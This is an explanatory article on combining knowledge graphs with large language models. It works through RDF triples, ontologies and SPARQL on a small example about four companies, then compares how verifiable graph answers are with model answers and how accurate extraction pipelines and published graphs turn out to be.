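# Knowledge graphs and large language models: can structured facts make answers verifiable?

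## Knowledge graphs, language models and an example question

A knowledge graph stores facts by representing things as nodes and the named relations between them as links. Google introduced one under that name in 2012, and Amazon, Bloomberg, LinkedIn and many other companies followed. A few large ones, including Wikidata, are free for anyone to use. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It composes answers by making these predictions one after another.

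*Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) sorts early attempts to combine the two into those that use graphs to supply models with facts, those that use models to help build graphs, and those in which both play an equal part. People who supply a model with facts from a graph usually hope that structured facts will be easier to look up, trace and correct than those in the model's memory.

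### Nine facts about four companies

Take a small graph about four invented companies. It holds nine facts.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | owns | Birch |
| Acme | owns | Delta |
| Birch | owns | Cedar |
| Birch | is based in | Cork |
| Cedar | is based in | Dublin |
| Delta | is based in | Lyon |
| Cork | is in | Ireland |
| Dublin | is in | Ireland |
| Lyon | is in | France |

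The question is which companies that Acme controls, directly or through others, are based in Ireland. The answer is Birch and Cedar. Establishing that Birch qualifies requires three rows, and Cedar requires four because Acme owns it only through Birch. Delta also belongs to Acme but is based in Lyon. The graph records only ownership, without percentages, so this example counts a chain of "owns" links as control. In a real company register, somebody would have to decide when ownership counts as control, since a small stake does not usually bring control.

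Each row is a triple, one fact in the form subject, relation, object. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the Web, maintains the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the most widely used format for such data. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) calls the relation a "predicate" and defines a graph as a set of triples. If *E* is the set of things and *R* the set of relations, a knowledge graph is a subset of *E* × *R* × *E*.

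A list of rows becomes a graph because the same thing can be the object of one triple and the subject of another. Birch is the object of the first row and the subject of the third, and the path from Acme to Cedar runs through it. This works only if both rows refer to the same Birch, which a shared name cannot guarantee. Wikidata has two entries labelled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for his first album. RDF therefore gives each thing an identifier, a string like a web address that is unique across the Web. Wikidata's identifiers end in Q303 for the singer and Q610926 for the album. Dates, quantities and text can appear in a triple as plain values, but only in the object position.

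A triple has no room for a source or a date. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) adds a way to make statements about statements, by using a whole triple as the object of another. In its example, a graph records that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell, without asserting that this is her name. Wikidata's editors attach references and dates to each statement. A record of where a fact came from is called its provenance, and none of the nine triples above has any.

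### What the ontology adds

Nine things and three relations allow 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 different triples, and the graph contains nine of them. Many of the others are nonsense, such as "Lyon owns France". Software can detect the nonsense using an ontology, a machine-readable description of which kinds of things and relations a graph contains and how they may combine.

A class is a kind of entity, and the example needs only company, city and country. Each relation has a domain, the class its subjects belong to, and a range, the class its objects belong to. "Owns" has company as both domain and range. "Is based in" has company as its domain and city as its range, and "is in" has city as its domain and country as its range. With four companies, three cities and two countries, these domains and ranges allow 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 34 triples.

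In RDF's formal semantics, domain and range are rules for drawing conclusions, so they don't keep the other 209 out. Suppose a clerk enters "Dublin owns Cedar" by mistake. The domain of "owns" is company, so a program applying the rule concludes that Dublin is a company, without reporting an error. To expose the mistake, the ontology must also declare that company and city are disjoint, meaning that they have no members in common. Dublin is already a city because Cedar is based there, so the graph then contains a contradiction. RDF's basic vocabulary has no term for disjointness, but OWL, a richer language for ontologies, does. Even then, W3C doesn't require software to look for contradictions, so an ontology catches errors only when somebody runs a program that checks for them.

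### Asking the question in SPARQL

SPARQL is the standard language for querying graphs made of triples. A query consists mainly of triple patterns, which are triples with a variable in one or more positions, and the software looks for every way of filling in the variables so that all the patterns match triples in the graph. The example question comes out like this:

```
SELECT ?company
WHERE {
  :Acme     :owns+      ?company .
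  ?company  :isBasedIn  ?city .
  ?city     :isIn       :Ireland .
}
```

A question mark introduces a variable, and SELECT names the variable whose values the query returns. The colon stands for the part that all the identifiers share, which a working query would define in a line at the top.

The plus sign means "directly or through others". W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a draft successor to the 2013 standard, defines it as connecting two things by one or more steps of the same relation. One step of "owns" from Acme reaches Birch and Delta, and a second step, from Birch, reaches Cedar. The next pattern finds their cities, Cork, Lyon and Dublin. The last pattern keeps only the cities in Ireland, which leaves Birch and Cedar. Without the plus sign, the query would return only Birch.

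Ownership among real companies can be circular. If Cedar held shares in Acme, a badly written program might follow the loop forever. The operator's definition rules out infinite results, and the query returns each company only once, however many routes lead to it.

### What a missing fact means

Of the 34 triples that fit the ontology, 25 are not in the graph. One of them is "Acme is based in Dublin", and the graph gives no other location for Acme. Under the open-world assumption, which RDF and OWL adopt, a missing triple is unknown, so Acme may well be based in Dublin even though nobody has entered it. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing triple is false. People rightly read a railway timetable this way because they trust the railway to list every train.

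SPARQL results can be read under either the open-world or the closed-world assumption. A yes-or-no query for "Acme is based in Dublin" returns "false", which strictly means that the data contains no match. Both names in the list "Birch and Cedar" follow from the nine triples under either assumption, but the claim that there are no others requires the closed-world assumption, since Acme might own a fifth company that is missing from the graph. The answer given above treats the nine triples as complete. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. A graph can return every answer that its contents support, but users often cannot tell whether those contents cover everything they asked about.

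Someone who wants missing facts to count as errors can declare the required facts separately in SHACL, another W3C language, for checking a graph against stated conditions. If one condition is that every company must have a location, a SHACL validator would report Acme because the graph gives no location for it.

### Two real graphs

Wikidata is a general-purpose graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. BigDATAwire (2025) put it at about 116 million items and about 16 billion triples in July 2025, and by October 2026 it had passed 123 million entries of all types. Its size has become a practical problem for the query software, Blazegraph, which has had no major update since 2015. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles. In January 2026 the Foundation finished splitting the query service into one graph for these articles and one for everything else, according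 to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), an opinion piece by a contributor who works on tools affected by the split. Editors still work on a single Wikidata, but a question that spans both graphs now needs a two-part query, which Bluerasberry considers too difficult in practice. A search for a scientist's papers in the main graph alone can return nothing even though Wikidata lists them, and a user who applied the closed-world reading would wrongly conclude that the papers don't exist. The Foundation plans to move all queries to a newer engine, QLever, by the end of June 2027.

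UniProt, a protein catalogue run by three bioinformatics institutes, covers a narrower subject but holds far more triples. Its SPARQL service held about 217.5 billion of them in the last release of 2025. In January 2026 UniProt (2026) counted 203,130,941 protein entries in its main database. Only 574,627 of these, fewer than three in a thousand, belong to Swiss-Prot, the part that human curators review, and software annotates the rest.

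### What a language model has to go on

Parametric knowledge is what a language model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a fact the way a row of the table does. In *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2023), Pan, Razniewski and colleagues pointed out that people can extract some of this knowledge in precise form, for instance by asking who was the first person on the moon. Other parts, such as how a model distinguishes friendly phrases from hostile ones, can't be translated exactly into symbols. They also reported that models of the time did much worse on subjects that the training text seldom mentions than on famous ones. It would seldom mention a small private firm like Cedar.

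A language model hallucinates when it produces statements based on neither reality nor its training data. Hogan and colleagues asked three models which winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, were born in Latin America. The only correct answer is Manuel Blum, who was born in Venezuela. One model added a man who never won the award. Another added Silvio Micali, a real winner, but listed his country of birth as Italy in the same entry. The third returned no names. Only the first mistake is a hallucination in the strict sense. The second model misapplied the birthplace condition, and the third left out Blum. Newer models may well answer this question correctly, but the distinction still matters because the three mistakes call for different checks.

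Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses a search engine or similar index to fetch relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its weights alone. GraphRAG guides the search with a graph, which a model has usually extracted from the documents. The answer still depends on what the search finds and how the model uses it. When Hogan and colleagues asked an assistant with web search for the European fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery, the assistant reported searching six sites and gave five names. All five were correct, but the association's website listed 201 European fellows.

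### Three routes to Birch and Cedar

Suppose now that the four companies are real and that their filings are public.

A user can put the question to a language model on its own. If the filings were in its training text, the model may reply "Birch and Cedar". The user can then ask for an explanation, which might run from Acme through Birch to Cedar. But that explanation is also generated text, and Pan, Luo and colleagues note that such explanations can contain hallucinations. The reply has no list of sources to open. The user can repeat the question, perhaps in other words, to see whether the answer changes, or look up each company in a register.

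With retrieval, the system first searches the filings. It might find Acme's annual report, which lists Birch and Delta as subsidiaries, and a notice that Birch has bought Cedar. The notice may not mention Acme, so a search for Acme's name could miss it. The model reads the retrieved passages and writes its answer, possibly with citations. A reader can then compare the answer with the passages sentence by sentence. However, the reader cannot tell from the passages how the model combined them, or whether it took a step from memory. For example, the filings might never state that Cork is in Ireland, in which case the model would have to supply that fact itself.

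On the third route, a person or a language model translates the user's question into a SPARQL query, and a database runs it. The reader can then inspect the query, the rows it returned and the graph. Anyone with access can run the query again on the same data and get the same rows, and for many pairs of differently worded queries it is possible to prove that they return the same results on any data. This query returns two names, and the plus operator leaves out the companies along the way, so a reader who wonders why Cedar is on the list needs a second query, for Cedar's owner, to find Birch. The reader can then check the four triples one at a time and, if the graph's maintainers recorded provenance, the filing behind each. The reader still has to read the query to judge whether it was the right one for the question.

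## Why structured facts are said to be verifiable, and what that covers

Most arguments for giving a language model a knowledge graph say it is useful because readers can inspect the query, the rows it returns and the graph. These arguments began as a defence of graphs, because in 2019 it was unclear whether a model could replace them entirely.

### From replacement to partnership

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a language model ranked the right word first. Their best model was BERT-large, which had 340 million weights, few by later standards. They compared it with a graph that software had extracted from sentences known to state the tested facts. On about 5,500 facts about people's births and deaths, BERT-large got 10.5 percent right and the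 extracted graph 7.6 percent. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the scores were 32.3 and 33.8 percent. BERT-large got 74.5 percent right on one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, and 24.3 percent on many-to-many relations, such as "owns", since a company can have several subsidiaries and several owners.

The model's scores were low, but it roughly matched the extraction software without anyone labelling data or choosing in advance which relations to cover. Petroni and colleagues suggested that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to graphs extracted from text. We can learn less from their experiment about graphs that people curate, because the larger test used Wikidata as its answer key, so no model could have outscored Wikidata there.

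Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, replied that models could help people maintain graphs but not replace them. People can look up what a graph contains, whereas a model assigns some probability to every possible completion. GPT-3 gave a 67 percent probability that the computer scientist Yann LeCun was a citizen of France and 26 percent for Canada. He is a citizen of France and the United States, so Wikidata, which listed only France, was incomplete but not wrong. GPT-3 also named a wife for Alan Turing, who never married, whereas Wikidata explicitly records "no value" for his spouse.

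Razniewski and colleagues proposed using a language model to check claims before they enter a graph. Software would reject the claim that Leonardo da Vinci won the Turing Award, for example, if the model gave it a low probability. They also conceded that models can answer some questions that graphs can't. GPT-3 correctly named several people who had worked with Turing, while none of the major graphs had a relation for "worked with".

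In *Knowledge Bases and Language Models* (2023), Suchanek and Luu imagine an aircraft manufacturer that trains a model on its parts database and then throws the database away. A modern aircraft has millions of parts, so even if the model had a 99 percent chance of reporting each one, thousands could be missing. A database gives the same answer every time, and its owners can audit it and correct it with a single command. But if 1 percent of its rows are wrong, the parts list will also contain thousands of errors, the same ones every time. Suchanek and Luu acknowledge that graphs can contain errors or go out of date, and that they need constant upkeep.

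In a 2023 paper, Pan, Razniewski and colleagues see a trade-off between precision, the share of stated facts that are right, and recall, the share of relevant facts that a system can supply. YAGO, a graph derived from Wikipedia and Wikidata, has a claimed accuracy above 95 percent. Google never put its semi-automatic Knowledge Vault into production, partly because it missed a target of 99 percent accuracy. In another 2023 paper, a different group, Pan, Luo and colleagues, write that graphs are hard to build, are usually incomplete and do not help with understanding ordinary language.

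Denny Vrandečić, a founder of Wikidata, was more confident in his keynote *The Future of Knowledge Graphs in a World of Large Language Models* (2023). He wanted systems to "overfit for truth", meaning they should store facts exactly instead of generalising from them. He said that knowledge graphs could solve all the faults he listed in language models, including invented facts, inconsistent answers and poor coverage of obscure subjects. But he also suggested marking anything a graph can't express as "it's complicated", so that software wouldn't rely on the graph there. Wikidata's editors can already record that a value doesn't exist, as with the children of Elizabeth I, or that nobody knows it.

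By 2025, Hogan and colleagues, including Vrandečić, had added search engines to the comparison and based it on users' needs. They rated knowledge graphs, language models and search engines on fifteen dimensions. They found graphs precise, transparent and easy to correct, but graphs have patchy coverage and can be out of date, and few people can write the queries. Search engines and language models cover far more and accept questions in plain language.

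### What the graph guarantees

In this debate, "verifiable" can refer to any of six properties, and each holds only under certain conditions.

A single fact in a graph, such as "Cedar is based in Dublin", is one row that anyone can look up, dispute or delete. A search for a missing row returns nothing, whereas a model asked about something it didn't learn in training may answer anyway. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens. Its current test has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers the rate.

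In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on this test, 79 percent. Its net score, which the firm says rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, was 67. This implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, or somewhat more than half of those it did not answer correctly. That share was only 4 percent for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, came third with 8 percent, so a low rate does not indicate wide knowledge. Models have improved quickly on this test. When the firm launched it in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

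Tracing a fact to its source depends on recorded provenance, which shows only where an editor says the fact came from. A reader still has to open the source to see whether it supports the fact. A model's weights contain no such record. GPT-3 gave Warrington as the town where Turing died, but he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that the error came from reports about a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London, but they could not confirm this. Systems with retrieval, by contrast, can cite their sources.

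A correction to a graph reaches every program that queries the live version. If Cedar moves from Dublin to Lyon, an editor replaces one row, and the next query for Acme's Irish companies returns only Birch. A downloaded copy keeps the old city, and so does a duplicate entry for Cedar under another identifier. A mistaken edit spreads just as fast. Hogan and colleagues point out that removing faulty text from a language model's training data and retraining may not remove the error, because an answer can combine pieces of several texts. A user can put the correct fact into the prompt instead, but the correction applies only to prompts that include it.

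The same query on the same data returns the same rows, unless it uses a random number or the current time, or the server cuts it off. Language models are less predictable, although the best have become very consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, without search or other tools, on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of a question that differ only in details such as names or the order of clauses. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. On average, they answered all four versions correctly on all four tries in 85.8 percent of families.

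Repeating a question made hardly any difference for the most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and 97.5 percent of the time on all four tries. Its score for whole families was lower, at 92.4 percent, because each family contains four different questions and the model can fail on any of them. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. By contrast, replacing "Acme" with another company's name in a SPARQL query doesn't change the rest of the query or how the database runs it.

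These figures probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and on text-only families the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent. The comparison with SPARQL is also limited, because a model that translates the question afresh each time may write a different query on the second try, and the database will then return different rows.

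A graph also lets people count and list everything it contains. In 2021 the Turing Award had 73 winners, and Wikidata listed them all. To get the same list from GPT-3, Razniewski and colleagues would have had to read down a ranking that mixed winners with other people, with no rule for where to stop. Hogan and colleagues give the harder example of listing the many thousands of musicians who have covered Bob Dylan songs. They consider a near-complete list virtually impossible to get from a model or a search engine, even though the information is on the Web.

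But a complete list of what the graph contains may still omit many facts, such as a fifth company that Acme might own. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, observes that graphs have no standard way to declare what they cover. Wikidata's "no value" marker makes such a declaration, but only for one fact at a time. Zappa proposes that maintainers declare which regions of a graph are complete, so that a system can refuse questions outside them, but nobody has built this yet.

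Finally, software can test a graph for contradictions. It can use the ontology to catch "Dublin owns Cedar", but if the clerk enters Cork instead of Dublin as Cedar's location, nothing conflicts and the software won't detect the error. It can also miss some real conflicts because bare triples don't record the conditions of an observation. In Zappa's example, two databases report different sugar molecules attached at the same position on a protein. The reports contradict each other if both observations were made under the same conditions, but otherwise both may be right, and the triples don't show which is the case.

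Besides proving that two queries are equivalent, one can prove that the results of one query will always be among the results of another. Hogan and colleagues give the example of "countries that are islands" and "countries". With a language model, one can only ask both questions and compare the answers.

### Four conditions for a correct answer

All six properties concern the stored facts and how the database handles them. A correct answer also depends on four conditions, none of which exact execution guarantees: the query expresses the question, the facts it uses are true, no fact it needs is missing, and the final text reports the result faithfully. If all four hold and the database works as specified, the answer is correct.

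Each can fail in the Acme example without any error message:

- The query lacks the plus sign. The database runs it perfectly and returns only Birch.
- If Cedar has left for Lyon and nobody has updated the graph, the correct query still returns Cedar.
- If the row placing Dublin in Ireland is missing, Cedar drops out. Had the user asked which of Acme's companies are outside Ireland, a query that took the missing row as false would have wrongly included Cedar.
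- The database returns Birch and Cedar, and the model that turns the rows into a sentence writes that all of Acme's companies are in Ireland.

These are silent errors, wrong answers that give no sign of being wrong. A careful reader might catch most of them. The missing plus sign is visible in the query, the filing behind Cedar's row might show the move, and the reader can compare the sentence with the rows. Missing facts are the hardest to notice because they leave nothing in the result to inspect.

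The four failure rates together set a minimum for the system's accuracy. Suppose that, out of all questions, the query is wrong for 10 percent, at least one false fact enters the result for 5 percent, a needed fact is missing for 5 percent, and the final text misreports the result for 1 percent. The share of questions with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of these rates, so:

accuracy ≥ 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.79

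The bound of 79 percent holds however the failures are related. Accuracy is exactly 79 percent when no two failures affect the same question and every failure makes the answer wrong. If the failures were independent, all four conditions would hold for 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 80.4 percent of questions. If every other failure fell on a question whose query was already wrong, that share would be 90 percent. Accuracy can be higher than this share because a wrong query sometimes returns the right rows by luck.

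The rates are for answers, and they can be much higher than the rates for single facts. The answer "Birch and Cedar" depends on six triples, since both companies share the row "Acme owns Birch". If 1 percent of triples were false, and these six were as error-prone as the rest, up to 6 percent of answers that depend on six triples would include a false triple. An accuracy of 99 percent per fact, the target that Knowledge Vault missed, would therefore not be enough to keep such errors within the 5 percent assumed above.

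Halving the number of wrong queries would raise the minimum from 79 to 84 percent, while eliminating every misreported result would raise it only to 80.

### Whether better models make graphs unnecessary

Graphs take a lot of human work, while models keep improving without any effort by their users. In the blog post *Knowledge Graphs*, Kellogg (2026), a software architect, turns this into an objection based on Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. As Kellogg summarises it, Sutton's lesson is that the AI methods that work best are those that improve as computing power grows. Kellogg asks whether a system would become twice as good if its model were replaced with one twice as good. He admits that this stretches Sutton's point, but he thinks the logic is the same. A graph with a hand-designed ontology fails his test. Experts have to design it, and it holds only what they, or more likely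 a committee, thought valuable, so users who need something else won't find it there.

This objection has some support, because several weaknesses once held against models have shrunk. In 2023 Pan, Razniewski and colleagues reported that models could struggle even with simple arithmetic. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 tries for 98.3 percent of the families that involve arithmetic, sorting and similar rule-following. GPT-3's mistakes about Turing are also poor evidence about the models of 2026.

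Kellogg himself ended up using graphs for work that needs what he calls "systematic repeatable completeness". He keeps one to follow AI news. It stores observations, such as who reported or criticised what, and leaves the question of what is true until somebody runs a query. He told an AI agent to alert him to anything surprising, meaning anything that conflicted with the graph. For the next 12 hours it sent him news that he says he would otherwise have missed. When he had tried this with plain-text notes, he had to explain "surprising" at such length that he had in effect designed an ontology. Models also had to find the relevant observations in the notes each time, and the results varied.

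This is one user's experience, without measurements, but the need it describes doesn't depend on models being bad at recalling facts. Kellogg adds that ordinary code can process a graph far more efficiently than a model can, and that AI agents could maintain the graph. Using agents would remove much of the human labour that the objection is about, but it would also make the graph's truth and completeness depend on the models that maintain it.

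People who have spent their careers on graphs have raised similar doubts. A heading in Hogan's (2023) slides, *Knowledge Graphs in the age of Large Language Models*, was "The KG is dead, long live the LLM?" Vrandečić wrote in *How knowledge representation is changing in a world of large language models*, a year and a half after his confident keynote, that it was "not immediately clear" how structured knowledge would fit into a world that models were transforming. Troncy (2025), in *Building knowledge graphs for 20 years*, a keynote at one of the field's main conferences, asked whether researchers should continue building graphs, evolve them or abandon them. The International Semantic Web Conference staged a debate between "Team KG" and "Team LLM", and its announcement, *Debate on KGs and LLMs*, included the question of whether models would come to do everything graphs do.

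Hogan and colleagues reject the idea that language models make knowledge graphs obsolete. They cite wrong answers from models available by early 2025, but this evidence weakens as models improve. Their stronger evidence is what a graph's owners can do with it, such as list its contents or correct a fact in one place. A model doesn't make these things possible just by answering more questions correctly.

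Zappa accepts more of the criticism. He thinks the original aim was right, which was to put information in a form that machines can reason over. But he thinks the standards left out three things: the conditions under which a claim holds, the operations that software can perform on it, and a description of what a graph covers. He proposes adding all three. He presents this as a research agenda, and most of it remains to be built.

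Better models can also make graphs more useful. In the slides for his 2024 talk, Vrandečić calls models "good formal translators" that can turn questions into SPARQL. Writing the query is the step that fails most often in the example above. If a better model cut that failure rate from 10 to 2 percent, the minimum accuracy would rise from 79 to 87 percent. False and missing facts would then account for 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points of possible error, and a better model would reduce those only if somebody used it to maintain the graph.

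## Building the graph and measuring how many of its facts are right

The 79 percent minimum in the last section is based on the assumption that 5 percent of questions involve a false fact and another 5 percent a missing one. The real rates depend on how the triples got into the graph. Checking a sample of triples is enough to estimate the share that are false, but missing triples are much harder to count.

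### People, rules and language models

People can enter facts one at a time, as Wikidata's volunteers do with help from software. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) reports more than 300 bots and over 24,000 active users. A careful editor can notice that a filing is out of date or that two companies share a name. But careful reading is slow, and UniProt's curators have reviewed fewer than 0.3% of its entries.

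If the facts already sit in a database, rules can turn its rows into triples. For example, a rule can turn the registered-office column of a company register into an "is based in" triple for every company. The rule copies every row accurately, but if many companies register at their lawyer's address, it produces a false triple for each of them. DBpedia's software applies rules of this kind to Wikipedia. It extracts raw values, such as the share of China's area that is water, and adjusts many of them to fit DBpedia's ontology. *FactNet* (2026) describes another graph built by fixed rules, in which every fact is tied to text that people wrote.

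Many facts exist only in prose, which a language model can convert into triples. It can also write triples from memory. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5.1 list facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about everything those facts mentioned, and so on. This took 70 days and $6,992 in fees, and produced GPTKB 2.0, a graph with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things.

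### Where extraction from text goes wrong

When a model builds a graph like the Acme one from company filings, the pipeline usually splits the filings into passages, extracts facts from each, merges different names for the same thing, fits the results to an ontology, and records the sources.

Splitting a document can separate a fact from the words needed to understand it. A filing may define "the Company" as Birch on page 1 and report on page 40 that the Company has bought Cedar. A model that sees only page 40 can't tell who the buyer is. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for technical documents that shows the model a few preceding passages as context. That would help if the definition were on page 39, but a few passages would not reach back to page 1.

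During extraction, the model can miss a fact, invent one, or swap subject and object so that Cedar owns Birch. It can also drop a condition, turning "Birch will buy Cedar if the regulator approves" into "Birch owns Cedar". Abolhasani and colleagues store conditions and dates as annotations on the triple, but the example query would still return Cedar because it doesn't check annotations.

Merging can fail in two ways. If the pipeline treats "Birch" and "Birch Ltd" as different firms, so that Acme owns one and the other owns Cedar, the path from Acme to Cedar breaks. If it merges Acme's Birch with an unrelated firm of the same name, Acme gains subsidiaries it never had. Hu and colleagues faced both problems because GPT-5.1 produces names, not identifiers. For each new name, their software retrieved the five most similar entries, and a model decided whether one of them was the same thing. When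 they checked samples of these decisions, 9 of 100 matches between different names were wrong, as were 2 of 100 between identical names. For 5 of 100 entities, they found a duplicate that the model had failed to merge. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21, because it treats some countries and their governments as separate entities. A version that used names alone as identifiers listed 365.

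The next step is to fit the facts to an ontology. Without a fixed one, relations multiply. GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 of them, including "distanceToDresden", and a query for "owns" would miss any ownership recorded under another name. A fixed ontology avoids this but requires the pipeline to fit each fact into an available category. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, tested a pipeline that extracts facts about hackers and malware from security firms' threat reports, using 14 classes and 12 relations. It gave only 55 percent of entities the class that human annotators had chosen. For example, it often labelled hacker groups as ordinary organisations.

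Finally, the pipeline records the sentence each triple was extracted from. This makes it possible to check the triple later, though the sentence may support only part of it. GPTKB 2.0 has no such records because GPT-5.1 wrote the facts without reading any documents.

### Well-formed, supported and true

A triple is well-formed if it fits the ontology, supported if its source states it, and true if it matches the world. If a filing lists Dublin as the base of a company called Cedar, the triple "Cedar is based in Lyon" is well-formed, because Cedar is a company and Lyon is a city, but the filing doesn't support it. If Cedar has since moved to Lyon, that triple is true but still unsupported, while "Cedar is based in Dublin" is well-formed and supported but no longer true.

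Software can test only the first property without reading any text. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) compared about 600,000 DBpedia triples with the domains and ranges in DBpedia's ontology. Among 5,830 triples about randomly chosen entities, 48 percent matched the ontology and 18 percent conflicted with it. An example of a conflict is a triple that gave a physician's occupation as "Baghdad". The software couldn't judge the other 34 percent because the ontology didn't specify what the relation connects or the graph didn't specify an entity's class.

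Andrade and colleagues then rewrote some of the ontology's definitions and kept only triples that passed the filter. In a test on 50 well-known entities, human annotators accepted 98 percent of the remaining triples. But their instructions were to accept any triple that made sense, regardless of accuracy, so 98 percent is the share that seemed sensible, and some of those triples may be false. The filter also removed about 27 percent of the triples that the annotators accepted.

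### An audit of extraction from threat reports

Hakim and Song's pipeline adds a symbolic layer, a set of fixed rules that check each triple after a language model extracts it. The rules look for impossible combinations of classes, reversed subjects and objects, and triples that fit their source sentence poorly. They can reject, repair or flag a triple, and the software logs which rule acted. About four in five actions were flags, which leave the triple in the graph with a warning. The most common reason was that the source sentence only partly supported the triple.

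Hakim and Song state that the layer guarantees a source sentence, a validation status and a record of the rules applied, but not that the surviving triples are correct. They ran the pipeline with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 149 reports in which people had marked 1,824 triples. The pipeline produced 1,465 triples, of which 53 percent matched a marked one, and it found 43 percent of the marked triples.

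The other 47 percent are not all false. If the annotators overlooked a fact, a correct triple counts as an error, and the result also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the pipeline writes that a hacker group "uses Cobalt Strike" and the annotators wrote that it "deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon". Someone has to decide whether these are the same fact. Hakim and Song scored one set of triples under seven matching rules, using F1, a standard average of precision *P* and recall *R*:

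F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score ranged from 0.16, when the wording had to be identical, to 0.70, when similar meaning was enough. Among ten published systems compared under eight matching rules, 11 of the 45 pairs changed order depending on the rule. Only five of the twelve publications inspected described their matching rule well enough to reproduce it. A builder who chooses extraction software by its published F1 may therefore be comparing matching rules more than software.

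The symbolic layer also removed good triples. Across seven extraction models, between 31 and 69 percent of the triples it removed were correct according to the annotations. Precision rose slightly with the four models that ran on a provider's servers and fell with the three small ones that ran locally. Hakim and Song had developed the rules on the output of strong models. The small models assigned classes less precisely, so the rules rejected many of their triples for a wrong class even though the fact was right. Anyone who changes the extraction model should therefore test the rules again.

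### Measured accuracy

People have to look up triples to find out how many are true. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) lists results for three graphs, and Hu and colleagues checked their own.

| Graph | Origin of its triples | Triples judged | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Mostly Wikipedia, by rules | 1,386 | 99% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1's memory | 200 | 94.5% |
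| NELL | Web text, by extraction software | 1,860 | 91% |
| DBpedia | Wikipedia, by rules | 9,344 | 85% |

The table can't be used to rank the three ways of building a graph, because the NELL sample covers only sports, the DBpedia sample comes from a 2015 release, and the judges followed different procedures. GPT-5.1 also selected which facts to state, so it could omit those it was likely to get wrong. But the figures show that graphs built by rules can differ widely in accuracy, and that a graph without sources, such as GPTKB 2.0, can still be mostly true. Without sources, its users have no quick way to tell which triples are false.

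In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) instead collected three kinds of warning sign: statements that editors had deleted and never restored, statements marked as deprecated, and violations of Wikidata's own constraints. These revealed duplicate entities, missing triples and entities of the wrong type. This method can help editors find errors, but it can't measure the share of statements that are true, because it misses false statements that nobody has noticed and that break no constraint.

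Reference quality needs to be judged separately from accuracy. For each sampled triple, a reviewer can record whether it is true and whether the cited source states it. A true triple can cite a source that doesn't state it, and a user who opens that source won't be able to confirm the triple there.

### What a sample of 100 can tell

Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen triples and find 95 correct. The best estimate of the graph's accuracy is 95 percent, but another sample would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With *p* for the share correct in the sample, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are:

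(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 out of 100, this comes to (0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038, or about 89 to 98 percent. Over many such samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For GPTKB 2.0, 189 true triples out of 200 give an interval of about 90 to 97 percent.

The Wald interval is a simpler formula that drops the terms with *z*². Marchesin and Silvello warn in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* that it is misleading when accuracy is close to 100 percent. If all 100 sampled triples are correct, the Wald interval gives 100 percent with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval allows for an accuracy as low as 96 percent.

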